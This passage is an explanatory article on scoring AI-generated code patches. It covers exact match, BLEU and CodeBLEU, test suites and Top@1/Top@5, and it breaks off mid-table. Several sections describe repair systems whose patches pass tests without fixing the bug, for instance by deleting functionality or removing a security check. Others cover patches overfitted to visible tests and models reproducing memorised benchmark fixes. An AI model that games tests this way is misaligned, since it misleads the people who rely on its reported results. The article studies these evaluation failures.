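# Scoring AI-generated code patches by exact match or by tests, and what Top@1 and Top@5 show

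## What is scored when an AI system repairs code

Automated program repair is the branch of software engineering that builds tools to fix faulty programs with little or no human help. Its founding tool, GenProg, dates from 2009 and searched through small variants of a program, guided by tests. Since about 2020, researchers have turned to large language models. *A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) covers 189 papers on the subject. Newer systems include coding agents, which open and edit files and run tests across a whole repository before submitting a change.

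A repair task starts with a program P that fails to satisfy a specification S, a statement of what the program should do. The tool has to find a small change that makes P satisfy S. In practice, a set of tests usually stands in for S, and P fails at least one of them. An evaluator gives the tool many such tasks and reports the share it repairs. That share depends on the tool, on what the evaluator counts as a repair, and on how many tries the tool gets.

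### One bug and five patches

A bug is a fault that makes a program do something other than what it should. For example, a program might check whether a requested list position is too high before it fetches the element, and raise an error if it is. In a list of `size` elements with positions numbered from 0, the last valid position is `size - 1`, so the program should raise the error when `index >= size`. If the check is written as `index > size` instead, a request for position 3 in a three-element list passes the check, even though the last element is at position 2.

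A patch is a change to source code. *Automated Code Editing with Search-Generate-Modify* (Liu, Cetin and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the set of differences between the old and new versions, where each difference is a token that the patch deletes or inserts. A token is a short piece of text, such as a name or an operator. The patch needed here deletes `>` and inserts `>=`. When a human developer has already made that repair and a benchmark stores it with the task, it is the reference patch. Any patch the AI system proposes is a candidate patch.

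A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For this bug, a useful test looks up position 3 of a three-element list and checks that this produces an error. The buggy program fails the test and the repaired program passes. A set of tests is called a test suite.

Suppose a system proposes five candidates, and the evaluator's test suite tries only `index = size`, where the check should be true, and `index = size - 1`, where it should be false. Assume that `index` and `size` are integers and that `size` is never negative.

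| Candidate | Text of the check | At `size - 1` (should be false) | At `size` (should be true) | At `size + 1` (should be true) | Exact match | Thin suite | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `index >= size` | false | true | true | accepts | accepts | yes |
| B | `size <= index` | false | true | true | rejects | accepts | yes |
| C | `index > size - 1` | false | true | true | rejects | accepts | yes |
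| D | `index == size` | false | true | false | rejects | accepts | no |
| E | `index > size` | false | false | true | rejects | rejects | no |

Exact match accepts a candidate only if its text is the same as the reference patch, so it accepts only A. B is the same comparison with its sides swapped. C is equivalent to A because no integer lies between `size - 1` and `size`. With fractional numbers the two would differ, since on a three-element list 2.5 satisfies C but not A. C is also the only candidate that needs `size` to be non-negative, because subtracting 1 from the smallest integer a computer can store may wrap round to a huge positive number. B and C are both good repairs, so exact match makes two false rejections.

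The thin suite leads to the opposite error because it passes D, which catches a request for position 3 but lets through position 4, which the suite doesn't test. Researchers call a candidate that passes every test in the suite a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct. D is plausible but wrong, so counting it as a repair is a false acceptance. Adding a test at `size + 1` would make D fail.

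A correct patch does what the software should do on untested inputs too. The algebra proves this for A, B and C, which the three columns of results in the table could not do. Patches to real software seldom allow such a short proof. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) lists the three grounds on which researchers in practice label a patch correct or incorrect: it matches the developer's fix, it fails a test, or a person has reviewed it. A patch that passes all the tests, differs from the developer's fix and has not been reviewed has no established label. This would be true of B, C and D if nobody had reviewed them.

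Candidates like these appear in real evaluations. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45, about a quarter, differed syntactically from the developer's version. Some changed a different place in the code. Even a candidate like E, which merely repeats the buggy code, needs a rule if nobody has labelled it. Nafis counts it as incorrect because every buggy version executed in that study failed the tests that reveal its bug.

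### How a model produces several candidates

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities at the steps, and *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) writes this as

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

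where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the output. Some procedure then has to pick actual tokens from these probabilities, and the choice of procedure determines what kind of candidate list the evaluator gets.

For example, suppose the model has written `index` and assigns a probability of 0.5 to `>` and 0.3 to `>=`. After `index >`, it assigns 0.5 to `size` and spreads the remaining probability thinly over other names. After `index >=`, it assigns 0.9 to `size`. In both cases, the line ends after `size`.

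Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, which may not produce the most likely line. Here it picks `>`, then `size`, and returns the buggy line, E, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The correct line has a higher probability, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

Beam search keeps several partial outputs at once. With a beam of two, it keeps both `index >` and `index >=`, extends each, and finishes with `index >= size` first and `index > size` second. The result is a list ranked by probability, so "the first five candidates" means the five most probable on the list. *RepairLLaMA* (2023), which describes a version of the open model CodeLlama trained further on bug fixes, uses a beam of 10 to get 10 candidates per bug. Greedy decoding and beam search are both deterministic, meaning that a given model returns the same output every time for the same input, as the textbook *Foundations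 of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. A drawback of beam search is that its candidates tend to resemble each other. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a study of models that repair their own programs, gives this as a reason not to treat a beam of two as two real tries.

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. With the invented numbers and no further adjustment, about 27% of the draws would give the correct line and 25% the buggy one. A low temperature setting favours the most likely tokens even more, while a high one evens out the differences. By convention, a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding. Repeating the draw produces independent samples, some of which may be duplicates. How much a single sample reveals depends heavily on the problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems for which one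 sample from the model Codex passes the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

Independent samples have no ranking, so a system that must put one first needs a rule for choosing it. Nafis mentions ranking patches by how often the model generated the same one, by a learned score, or by the order in which they appeared. Such rules matter more than they used to, because conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Readers will probably find beam-search rankings mostly in papers on models trained specially for repair.

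The list of candidate patches for one bug can be long. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) had each model generate 200 patches per bug and found most of the correct ones among the first 30. Liu and colleagues' SARGAM tool generates up to 1,250 patches per bug, and they note that other tools often generate up to 5,000.

### Defects4J, HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified

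A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks used to compare systems. Much of the evidence on scoring comes from three benchmarks.

- Defects4J contains 854 real bugs from 17 open-source Java projects. Each comes with the developer's fix, cut down to the relevant changes, and with a test that fails before the fix and passes after it.
- HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, consists of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model writes a short function from a description.
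- SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues from GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. Software developers screened them for clear descriptions and fair tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) recounts. The system receives the issue and the codebase and has to produce a patch that passes tests it cannot see.

HumanEval tests writing code rather than repairing it, but the two tasks are closely related. *A Survey of Learning-based Automated Program Repair* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) adopts a formal definition in which a repair may differ from the buggy program by at most a distance ε. The task is only to check the existing program when ε is zero, and it becomes writing a program from scratch as ε grows without limit. The RepairLLaMA experiments took 162 tasks from a Java version of HumanEval that contains artificial bugs.

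SWE-bench Verified is no longer a trusted measure of the strongest models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because some tests reject working solutions and models had seen some of the tasks and fixes in training. The benchmark is still a useful example of how test-based scoring works.

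The same benchmark name can also refer to different sets of tasks. *RepairLLaMA* uses the 488 Defects4J bugs that lie within a single function, out of 835 in the collection at the time. Liu and colleagues keep only bugs confined to a single line, 75 of them from version 1.2. Evaluators also differ in what they tell the system. The standard setting in *PracRepair* (2026), a paper on a repair tool modelled on human debugging, gives the exact location of the faulty statements. This information can raise scores substantially. On the 488 bugs, the final RepairLLaMA model, which is told where the fault is, found a plausible patch for 195, while the best variant without that information found one for 79.

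### The acceptance rule and the counting rule

Every reported score depends on an acceptance rule and a counting rule. The acceptance rule determines whether a candidate patch counts as a repair, such as by exact match or by passing a given test suite. The counting rule combines these results across several candidates and many tasks into a single figure. Top@5, for example, is the share of tasks for which at least one of the first five candidates on the system's list is accepted. The name "Top@5" does not specify which acceptance rule was used.

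Suppose the system in the bounds-check example lists its candidates in the order D, B, E, C, A. Under exact match, the task is a failure at Top@1 and a success at Top@5, because A, the reference text, comes last. Under the thin suite, it is a success at both, but the Top@1 result is wrong because D passes the suite without repairing the code. If D and B were swapped, both Top@1 results would stay the same, but the suite's would be correct and exact match's would be wrong, because B is a repair that differs from the reference text.

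The RepairLLaMA experiments show how far the acceptance rule alone can move a score. The evaluators generated one set of candidates, 10 for each of the 488 Defects4J bugs, and counted a bug as soon as any of the 10 met the rule. They then applied four rules:

| Acceptance rule | Bugs counted | Share of 488 |
|---|---|---|
| Text identical to the reference patch | 124 | 25.4% |
| Same structure after parsing, whatever the formatting | 125 | 25.6% |
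| Equivalent in the judgement of human assessors | 144 | 29.5% |
| Passes all tests | 195 | 40.0% |

Every row uses the same model, bugs and patches. For 20 bugs, the assessors found an acceptable patch even though none matched the reference text exactly. For another 51, at least one patch passed every test, but the assessors judged none equivalent to the developer's patch.

The number of candidates counted can matter as much as the rule for accepting them. In their code-editing experiments, Liu and colleagues accept only exact matches and report both Top@1 and Top@5. On a dataset of short Java methods, CoditT5 scores 37.52% at Top@1, and SARGAM, which is built on top of it, scores 39.54%, a gain of two points. SARGAM scores 57.46% at Top@5, so counting five candidates instead of one adds almost 18 points, about nine times its gain over CoditT5 at Top@1.

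Some counting rules are harder to spot because they have no name. *PracRepair* reports the number of bugs for which at least one generated patch passes all the developer-written tests, but the label for this number does not include a k. *Defects4C* (2025), a benchmark of C and C++ bugs, includes a conversational setting that allows up to 10 attempts of three turns each and stops once an output passes every test. A "successful repair" in this setting can therefore take up to 30 tries.

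Papers also use the word "correct" for different acceptance rules. For SARGAM, Liu and colleagues call a patch correct when it is identical to the expected one. In *PracRepair*, a patch is correct if it matches the developer's fix or if the evaluators judge it equivalent by hand. For HumanEval, Chen and colleagues call a sample correct if it passes the unit tests. Candidate B would therefore be incorrect under SARGAM's definition and correct under the other two. If the thin suite served as the unit tests, candidate D would also be correct under HumanEval's definition.

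## Comparing a patch with the developer's repair

The acceptance rules that need the least computation compare the candidate patch with the reference patch without running the program. These rules differ in which variations they ignore.

### Text, tokens and syntax trees

The strictest rule requires the two patches to match character for character, including spaces and formatting. *RepairLLaMA* defines exact match this way. Under this rule, repairing the bounds check from the example with `index>=size`, without spaces, would count as a failure. Comparing tokens after removing spaces and comments avoids such failures.

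A looser rule compares syntax trees. A parser, the program that works out the grammar of code, turns a line into a tree in which each operator sits above the values it applies to. The tree leaves out layout. With many parsers it also leaves out unnecessary brackets, so `(index >= size)` also matches the reference.

For the five candidates as written, all three rules accept A and reject the rest. B, `size <= index`, means the same as `index >= size`, but its tree has a different operator and the operands are swapped. Comparing trees doesn't include the arithmetic needed to recognize that the two conditions are equivalent.

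How much the tree rule adds depends on the model. In the RepairLLaMA experiments, CodeLlama without further training matched the reference text for 52 of the 488 Defects4J bugs and the reference tree for 70. After further training on bug fixes, it matched the text for 124 and the tree for 125. That is a gain of 72 bugs by text, 55 by tree and 61 in the judgement of human assessors. Training on developers' fixes had apparently also taught the model their formatting, so part of its gain under exact match came from layout.

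### BLEU and CodeBLEU

Graded measures give a candidate a score for similarity instead of a yes or no. The best known is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It counts how many runs of consecutive tokens in the candidate also occur in the reference:

BLEU = BP · exp( (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N )

Here p₁ is the share of the candidate's single tokens that the reference also contains, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and so on, usually up to runs of four. BP is a penalty for candidates shorter than the reference.

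In the example, the whole line `if (index >= size) {` has seven tokens and six neighbouring pairs. If we count only single tokens and pairs to keep the arithmetic short, BLEU is the square root of p₁ · p₂, with no brevity penalty because no candidate is shorter than the reference.

| Candidate | Text of the check | Correct? | Tokens shared | Pairs shared | BLEU up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
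| A | `index >= size` | yes | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| B | `size <= index` | yes | 6 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 0.53 |
| C | `index > size - 1` | yes | 6 of 9 | 3 of 8 | 0.50 |
| D | `index == size` | no | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.76 |
| E | `index > size` | no | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.76 |

The two wrong candidates, D and E, score higher than B and C, the two correct candidates that differ from the reference. E is the buggy code itself. Any threshold low enough to accept B and C therefore also accepts D and E.

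CodeBLEU is an attempt to fix this by adding information about the structure of the code. It is a weighted average of four parts, usually with equal weights:

- ordinary BLEU;
- a version of BLEU in which the programming language's keywords count for more;
- syntax match, the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate's syntax tree;
- data-flow match, the share of the reference's links between variables, showing which values depend on which, that also occur in the candidate.

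Even with the additions, D and E score higher than B and C because of the two BLEU parts. The only keyword in the line is `if`, which all five candidates contain. B, C, D and E all keep the two variable names and change the comparison, so they tie on syntax if the tree records operators. They also tie on data flow, because every candidate reads the same two variables and assigns nothing.

### Three definitions of exact match

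Papers that report "exact match" may use different rules. *RepairLLaMA* uses a character-for-character match, and two papers from 2026 show how widely the term's meaning varies.

VulKey is a repair tool for security vulnerabilities. In *VulKey*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) count a vulnerability as repaired if at least one of 100 generated patches has the same tokens as the reference patch, ignoring spaces and comments. This rule ignores more differences than RepairLLaMA's and allows ten times as many tries. With 100 tries per vulnerability, VulKey scored 31.5% on 435 C and C++ vulnerabilities.

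*ComBench* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 200 compilation errors, which are faults that stop a program from building. It counts a patch as an exact match if the patch compiles and all of its changes are also in the developer's repair, again ignoring spaces and comments. The patch can therefore be smaller than the developer's. This suits the data because developers often combine a repair with other work. ComBench keeps only the changes in files connected with the error, but those files can still contain unrelated edits that no model could be expected to reproduce.

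On other benchmarks, the containment rule could count an unrepaired program as an exact match. Candidate E, for example, changes nothing, but it would count because every set of changes contains the empty set and the buggy bounds check already compiles. This problem doesn't arise in ComBench, because its programs don't compile until something changes.

Evaluators who publish an exact-match score should state what the comparison ignores, whether a partial match is enough, and how many candidate patches they allowed for each task.

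### What a match and a mismatch tell the evaluator

A match with the developer's repair is strong evidence that a patch is correct, provided the repair itself is correct. In *RunBugRun*, Prenner and Robbes (2023) question whether the commits in large collections of "bug fixes" really fix bugs, and point out that this is hard to tell when the code can't be run. For their own dataset of about 450,000 pairs of buggy and fixed programs from programming contests, they ran every submission on all the available tests and removed supposedly correct ones that failed. For ComBench, Li and colleagues rebuilt each project, reproduced the error and confirmed that the developer's changes made the build succeed. A benchmark that skips such checks may reward a system for reproducing a bad fix.

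A mismatch is much weaker evidence, because most bugs have more than one good repair. Of the 177 correct patches mentioned in the previous section, 45 differed from the developer's version. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2019) reported those numbers, using patches for Defects4J bugs from ten repair tools that predate large language models. The tools' creators had labelled the patches correct. Wang and colleagues then had three students check nearly every one and dropped those that failed.

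Of the 45, 33 made a different change in the same place, two made the same change in a different place, and ten differed in both respects. Most of the 33 involved conditions, as B and C do. For one bug in the Closure compiler, the developer deleted an `if` block. The tool SimFix kept the block but added a condition that can never be true at that point, so the block never runs. For a bug in the charting library JFreeChart, the developer reset two values while copying an object. SimFix recalculated them in another method 430 lines away. Comparing the text or trees of the two repairs would not show that they agree, so a reviewer has to trace the program.

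When the developer's patch was larger, tools were more likely to produce a repair that differed from it in both place and content. The developer's patch averaged 5.7 lines for bugs with such repairs, compared with 2.3 for bugs where a tool reproduced it. Exact match therefore probably rejects more good repairs for complicated bugs, because there are more ways to write one.

The figure of a quarter should not be carried over to other systems. Several later evaluations also had people judge whether patches were correct, which makes it possible to work out how many good repairs exact match missed:

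| Evaluation | Judged correct | Also an exact match | Missed by exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten older tools on Defects4J (Wang and colleagues) | 177 patches | 132 | 25% |
| *RepairLLaMA* on Defects4J | 144 bugs | 124 | 14% |
| *RepairLLaMA* on the Java version of HumanEval | 109 bugs | 75 | 31% |
| VulKey on C and C++ vulnerabilities (Li and colleagues) | 188 vulnerabilities | 137 | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on ComBench (Li and colleagues) | 73 errors | 48 | 34% |
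| GPT-5 on ComBench (Li and colleagues) | 82 errors | 40 | 51% |

The rows use different definitions of exact match and different standards of human judgement, so small differences between them mean little. But the range is wide. Exact match misses 14% of RepairLLaMA's good repairs on one benchmark and 31% on another, and even ComBench's lenient containment rule misses half of GPT-5's. No fixed correction would therefore turn an exact-match score into a share of correct repairs.

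How often a mismatch is a failed repair also depends on how good the system is. RepairLLaMA had no exact match for 364 Defects4J bugs, and assessors found a good repair for only 20 of these, about 5%. GPT-5 had no exact match for 160 of the ComBench errors, but 42 of its patches for them, about 26%, were correct. As systems improve, I expect exact match to understate their performance more, since a smaller share of their mismatches will be failures.

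### When the rule changes the ranking

Exact match can rank systems unfairly because it misses a larger share of good repairs for some systems than for others. On ComBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most exact matches, 48 to GPT-5's 40, but GPT-5 had more correct patches, 82 to 73. Gemini's correct patches were more like the developers' own. Newer models have replaced both, but the problem isn't specific to them.

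The *RepairBench* leaderboard (Silva and Monperrus, 2024) shows the same effect with syntax trees. Silva and Monperrus gave models 574 Java bugs and sampled ten patches for each. They estimated the chance that a single patch would have the same tree as the reference and the chance that it would pass all the tests, which they use to rank the models. Gemini 1.5 Pro led on matching trees with 12.5%, against 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude scored much higher on passing the tests, with 39.1% against Gemini's 28.2%.

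Exact match works better for comparing closely related systems. VulKey builds on the open model StarCoder, and Li and colleagues compared it with a StarCoder model trained on the same repairs but without VulKey's guidance. VulKey led by 7.6 percentage points under exact match and by a similar 6.7 points when security specialists judged the patches. Its relative gain was smaller under human judgement, at 18% instead of 32%, because the specialists accepted more of the baseline's repairs than exact match did.

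### Similarity scores compared with test results

BLEU and CodeBLEU have a more basic weakness, which a system that does nothing can expose. Haque, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *FixEval*, took rejected programs from programming contests and paired each with an accepted program by the same contestant. They trained two models of the time, PLBART and CodeT5, to turn the rejected version into the accepted one. In some runs they also told the model the contest site's verdict on the rejected program, such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". For comparison, they scored a baseline that returns the buggy program unchanged. These are the results for Java, in percent or on a scale of 0 to 100:

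| System | BLEU | CodeBLEU | Exact match | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged buggy program | 80.28 | 75.43 | 0 | 0 |
| PLBART | 58.49 | 57.23 | 0.45 | 7.51 |
| PLBART with verdict | 59.84 | 58.62 | 1.46 | 8.43 |
| CodeT5 | 62.31 | 63.37 | 2.96 | 8.65 |
| CodeT5 with verdict | 62.54 | 63.71 | 2.45 | 10.94 |

The unchanged program scores highest on both similarity measures by a wide margin, even though it repairs nothing, because a buggy program and its repair share most of their text. In a 100-token function with one wrong token, returning the function untouched gives a BLEU score of about 0.97. A model that rewrites the whole function can only lose similarity wherever it departs from the original, even if it removes the bug. Similarity scores for repairs should therefore be reported alongside the score of the unchanged code.

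Exact match passes this check, since the buggy program never equals its repair, but it can still mislead. Giving CodeT5 the verdict lowered its exact-match score from 2.96% to 2.45% but raised its pass@1 from 8.65% to 10.94%. A developer who relied on exact match would have removed useful information from the prompt. The two scores are not fully comparable, because Haque and colleagues computed the text scores on the full test set but ran the tests on only two program pairs per problem. Still, pass@1 is several times higher than exact match for every model, which is consistent with contest problems having many acceptable solutions.

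Chen and colleagues had found a similar problem when they introduced HumanEval. They plotted the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect Codex solutions to four of its problems, and the two distributions overlapped. Incorrect solutions often scored higher than correct ones, as D scores higher than B in the example.

Average scores can be more informative than scores for individual programs. When the unchanged program is excluded, CodeBLEU ranks the four Java systems in the FixEval table in the same order as pass@1. A likely reason is that better models write code closer to the reference on average, and averaging over many programs evens out the errors in individual scores.

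Results from four systems are limited evidence, but they are consistent with using CodeBLEU as a rough signal when comparing similar models on many tasks. They don't support accepting or rejecting a particular patch by its score. The agreement can also fail when one system behaves differently from the rest. If the unchanged program is added to the FixEval comparison as another system, it ranks first by CodeBLEU even though it is the worst.

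### Memorised repairs

Exact match doesn't show whether a language model worked out the developer's repair or reproduced it from memory. The repaired code in Defects4J, for example, has been online for years, so a model may have seen it. Exact match counts a memorized copy as correct but rejects an equally good repair that a model found itself if it differs from the developer's.

On Defects4J, 78.83% of GPT-3.5's correct patches and 87.42% of CodeLlama-7b's matched the developer's repair. These high rates alone are weak evidence of memorisation, because 75% of the correct patches in Wang and colleagues' collection were also identical to the developer's, and those came from tools without a language model. Many Defects4J repairs are short, and a short repair often has one obvious form.

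A more informative test is to change the buggy code so heavily that the original repair should no longer be correct. In such a test, GPT-3.5 still produced the original repair for 81.82% of the bugs, and CodeLlama-7b did so for 88.24%. Reasoning from the altered code would not lead to that repair, so recall is the more likely explanation.

The problem varies between models. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing* (2024) looked for benchmark code in common training datasets and measured how well models predicted it, assuming that a model predicts text it has seen unusually well. The older model codegen-multi showed strong signs of having memorised Defects4J, while Llama 3.1, trained on more data, showed limited signs. For VulKey, Li and colleagues could check for overlap directly, because StarCoder's developers provide a tool for searching its training data. They found 13 of their 435 test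 cases there, and VulKey had repaired only two of those, so memorised text can hardly explain its score.

A model can also learn a project's habits without having seen the repair itself. Many vulnerability datasets assign functions to the training and test sets at random, so both sets contain code from the same projects. *SeCuRepair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retested existing repair models after keeping each project entirely in one set. In relative terms, exact match fell by 88–90% and CodeBLEU by 21–30%. Much of the CodeBLEU score comes from code that the repair leaves unchanged, which a model can copy from the input whatever the project, so the smaller fall in CodeBLEU doesn't show that the models are robust.

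Switching to tests doesn't remove the problem of memorisation, because a memorised repair passes them too. *The SWE Bench Illusion* reports that models could name the file containing the bug up to 76% of the time from the issue description alone. A patch that doesn't match the developer's may also draw on memorisation. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* compared a version of the model Olmo-3-32B that had seen certain code in training with one that had not. The version trained on the code reproduced the code's behaviour to an extent that measures of textual overlap missed. Unlike tests, exact match rewards the memorised wording over any other correct answer. The best protection under either rule is to use bugs that developers fixed after the model's training data ends.

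### Why evaluators still use exact match

Comparing text takes almost no computing power and gives the same answer every time. Running programs takes so much computation that Haque and colleagues, whose test set had some 43,000 Java pairs, ran only two pairs per problem. Their programs were short and self-contained, whereas code from a large project needs the right compiler, libraries and settings before the evaluator can run any tests.

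Patches can't be tested on many datasets. Prenner and Robbes list seven large collections of bug fixes that can't be executed because they contain only code fragments or lists of changes. Each collection has between 58,000 and several million examples. The executable benchmarks in their survey, such as Defects4J, are far smaller.

Repairs to security vulnerabilities are the hardest to test. Yang and colleagues note that real-world vulnerability datasets lack build environments and tests at the necessary scale. Li and colleagues explain in the VulKey paper why such tests are hard to write. In one kind of vulnerability, a program checks that a user may write to a file and then opens it. Both steps work as intended, but an attacker can replace the file with a link to a protected one between the two steps. An ordinary test would pass both before and after the repair, so a useful test would have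 to carry out the attack with the right timing and in the right environment. Passing it would show only that this particular attack fails.

Researchers often have to choose between a large evaluation without tests and a small one with them. Li and colleagues did both. They used exact match on 435 C and C++ vulnerabilities, and tests on a separate set of 35 Java vulnerabilities that come with tests demonstrating the flaw.

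Exact match therefore remains the main measure in some current work on vulnerabilities, including *VulKey*, and a secondary one elsewhere. ComBench also checks whether a patch compiles and has people judge whether it preserves the intended behaviour, but exact match is the strictest of its three measures. Yang and colleagues also use similarity to the reference in training, where the reward is the average of four similarity scores, for text, syntax, data flow and the order in which statements can run. This gives partial credit to repairs that differ from the reference, though similar code may still be wrong.

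When no tests exist, people can review some of the mismatches. For each vulnerability, Li and colleagues chose the five VulKey patches most similar to the developer's repair and had three authors with security experience judge them. This raised the count from 137 to 188. The new count is probably still an underestimate, because a good repair that looks very different from the developer's, like the one 430 lines away in JFreeChart, might not be among the five.

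## Running the patch against tests

Functional evaluation judges a patch by running the patched program instead of comparing the patch's text with a reference. The usual model is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request (a developer's proposed change to a project) that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. The edits to test files became the task's tests, and the remaining edits became the reference patch.

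### From patch to verdict

Before any system attempts a task, the benchmark's builders run the task's tests on the old code, apply the reference patch and run them again. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second are fail-to-pass tests. Tests that pass both times are pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests. Tests that still fail on the second run do not count toward the score.

To score a candidate patch, the evaluation script then does the following:

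1. It restores the repository to the version just before the developer's repair.
2. It activates an environment with the Python version and libraries that this release needs, and installs the project.
3. It adds the developer's tests.
4. It applies the candidate patch. If the patch doesn't fit the files, the script trims unneeded context lines, recalculates the line numbers and tries again.
5. It runs the test files that the developer's pull request changed and saves the output in a log.
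6. It reads the result of each test from the log.
7. It records a success if every fail-to-pass test and every regression test passed.

A test that is missing from the log counts as failed. A patch scores zero if the script can't apply it or if it stops the test command from running. In the first experiments, in 2023, only 43% of Claude 2's patches could be applied, so most of its failures happened before any test ran.

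The official evaluation service now runs these steps in containers, which package a program with its libraries so that it behaves the same on every machine. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that partial fixes, patches that break something else and invalid patches all count equally as failures. An evaluator who wants to know why a system failed therefore has to keep the logs as well as the verdicts.

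### What each kind of test can establish

The bounds check from the first section shows why both kinds of test are needed. The buggy version is `index > size` and the reference patch is `index >= size`.

| Test | Buggy code | Reference patch | Kind of test | Candidate D, `index == size` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position `size` must raise an error | fails | passes | fail-to-pass | passes |
| Position `size - 1` must not | passes | passes | regression | passes |
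| Position `size + 1` must raise an error | passes | passes | regression | fails |

The fail-to-pass test shows that a patch changes the reported behaviour in the one case tested. D passes it but no longer catches position `size + 1`, which the buggy code did catch. Only the second regression test reveals this. The first guards against the opposite mistake, a patch that raises an error for every position.

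Each SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, but only 40% have two or more, so for most tasks a single test is the only check that the patch fixes the issue. There are more regression tests, with a median of 51 per task. But the script runs only the test files that the developer's pull request changed, so a patch can break another part of the project without failing a test.

Tests also differ in how much they check. Wu and colleagues point out that a test can run a changed line without checking its effect. For example, a test that called the bounds check but ignored the result would run the repaired line, and all five candidates would pass.

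### How researchers came to separate plausible from correct

A patch that passes every test is plausible but not necessarily correct, as candidate D shows. Repair researchers took this distinction seriously only after a re-examination of GenProg, the field's founding tool. GenProg's developers had counted a bug as repaired when a patch passed the tests, and they reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs.

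Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, obtained the patches, ran the patched programs on the same test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They then analysed each patch that passed:

| | Patches | Bugs with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
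| Plausible when rerun | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

The first drop, from 414 patches to 110, came from faults in the test harness, the scripts that run the tests and collect the results. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without signalling an error, not that its output was correct. For the programming language PHP, the test script is written in PHP and the harness ran it on the patched version, so a bad patch could corrupt the program used to test it.

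The second drop is due to weak tests. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Often only the failing test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature made the test pass without breaking any others. In one libtiff bug, a check against integer overflow was wrong, and GenProg's patches removed it, which reopened a security hole that the developers had closed in an earlier version.

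Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how little was needed to get such results. On the same 105 bugs, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct patches for three, more than GenProg in both cases.

Qi and colleagues supported each judgement that a plausible patch was incorrect by writing a new test that exposed the error. They also corrected the harness, added the new tests and reran GenProg in the cases where it had produced incorrect patches. It found 13 more patches, all wrong. After they added tests against those too, it found none. The added tests stopped the incorrect patches from being accepted, but they couldn't help GenProg find repairs that its search didn't reach.

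*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) credits Qi and colleagues with introducing the idea of a plausible patch. It also describes a lasting difference between software engineering researchers, who try to establish whether a patch is correct, and AI researchers, who often rely on the tests alone.

### Tests the system has seen

A second study from 2015, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the problem with tests instead of human judgement. Smith, Barr and colleagues collected 998 buggy programs students had submitted in an introductory C course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the assignment text and one generated mostly by a program that analysed a model solution. The researchers gave GenProg the instructor's tests and withheld the others.

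GenProg returns only patches that pass all the tests it is given, but its median patch passed just 75.0% of the withheld tests, and the mean was 68.7%. Researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data but not new data. The students' own repairs also overfitted, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between these and GenProg's patches. Patches built with a larger share of the instructor's tests passed more of the withheld tests.

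One assignment shows how overfitting happens. Students had to write a function that returns the middle value of three numbers. GenProg received the six generated tests but not the instructor's seven. The buggy program failed one test in each suite. The second number was smaller than the first in only one of the generated tests, with the inputs 2, 0 and 1, where the third number happened to be the answer. GenProg's patch returned the third number in almost every case where the second was smaller than the first. It passed all six generated tests but returned 8 instead of 6 for the inputs 6, 2 and 8. The patched program failed two of the instructor's tests, one more than before the patch.

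A repair tool can use Defects4J's bug-exposing tests while it searches for a patch, but it has no access to SWE-bench's tests. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, consider working without the tests closer to practice because developers seldom have one ready when someone reports a bug. Many systems instead have a language model write a test from the issue description, which brings back the problem that Smith and colleagues measured.

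In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) studied test overfitting on TDD-Bench Verified, a set of 449 tasks drawn from SWE-bench Verified. They took patches from the repair system Agentless and tests from e-Otter++, a tool that uses a language model to write a test for an issue. When a patch and its generated test disagreed, the model could revise either one, for up to 15 rounds. Ahmed and colleagues then ran the benchmark's withheld tests on the patches.

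| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
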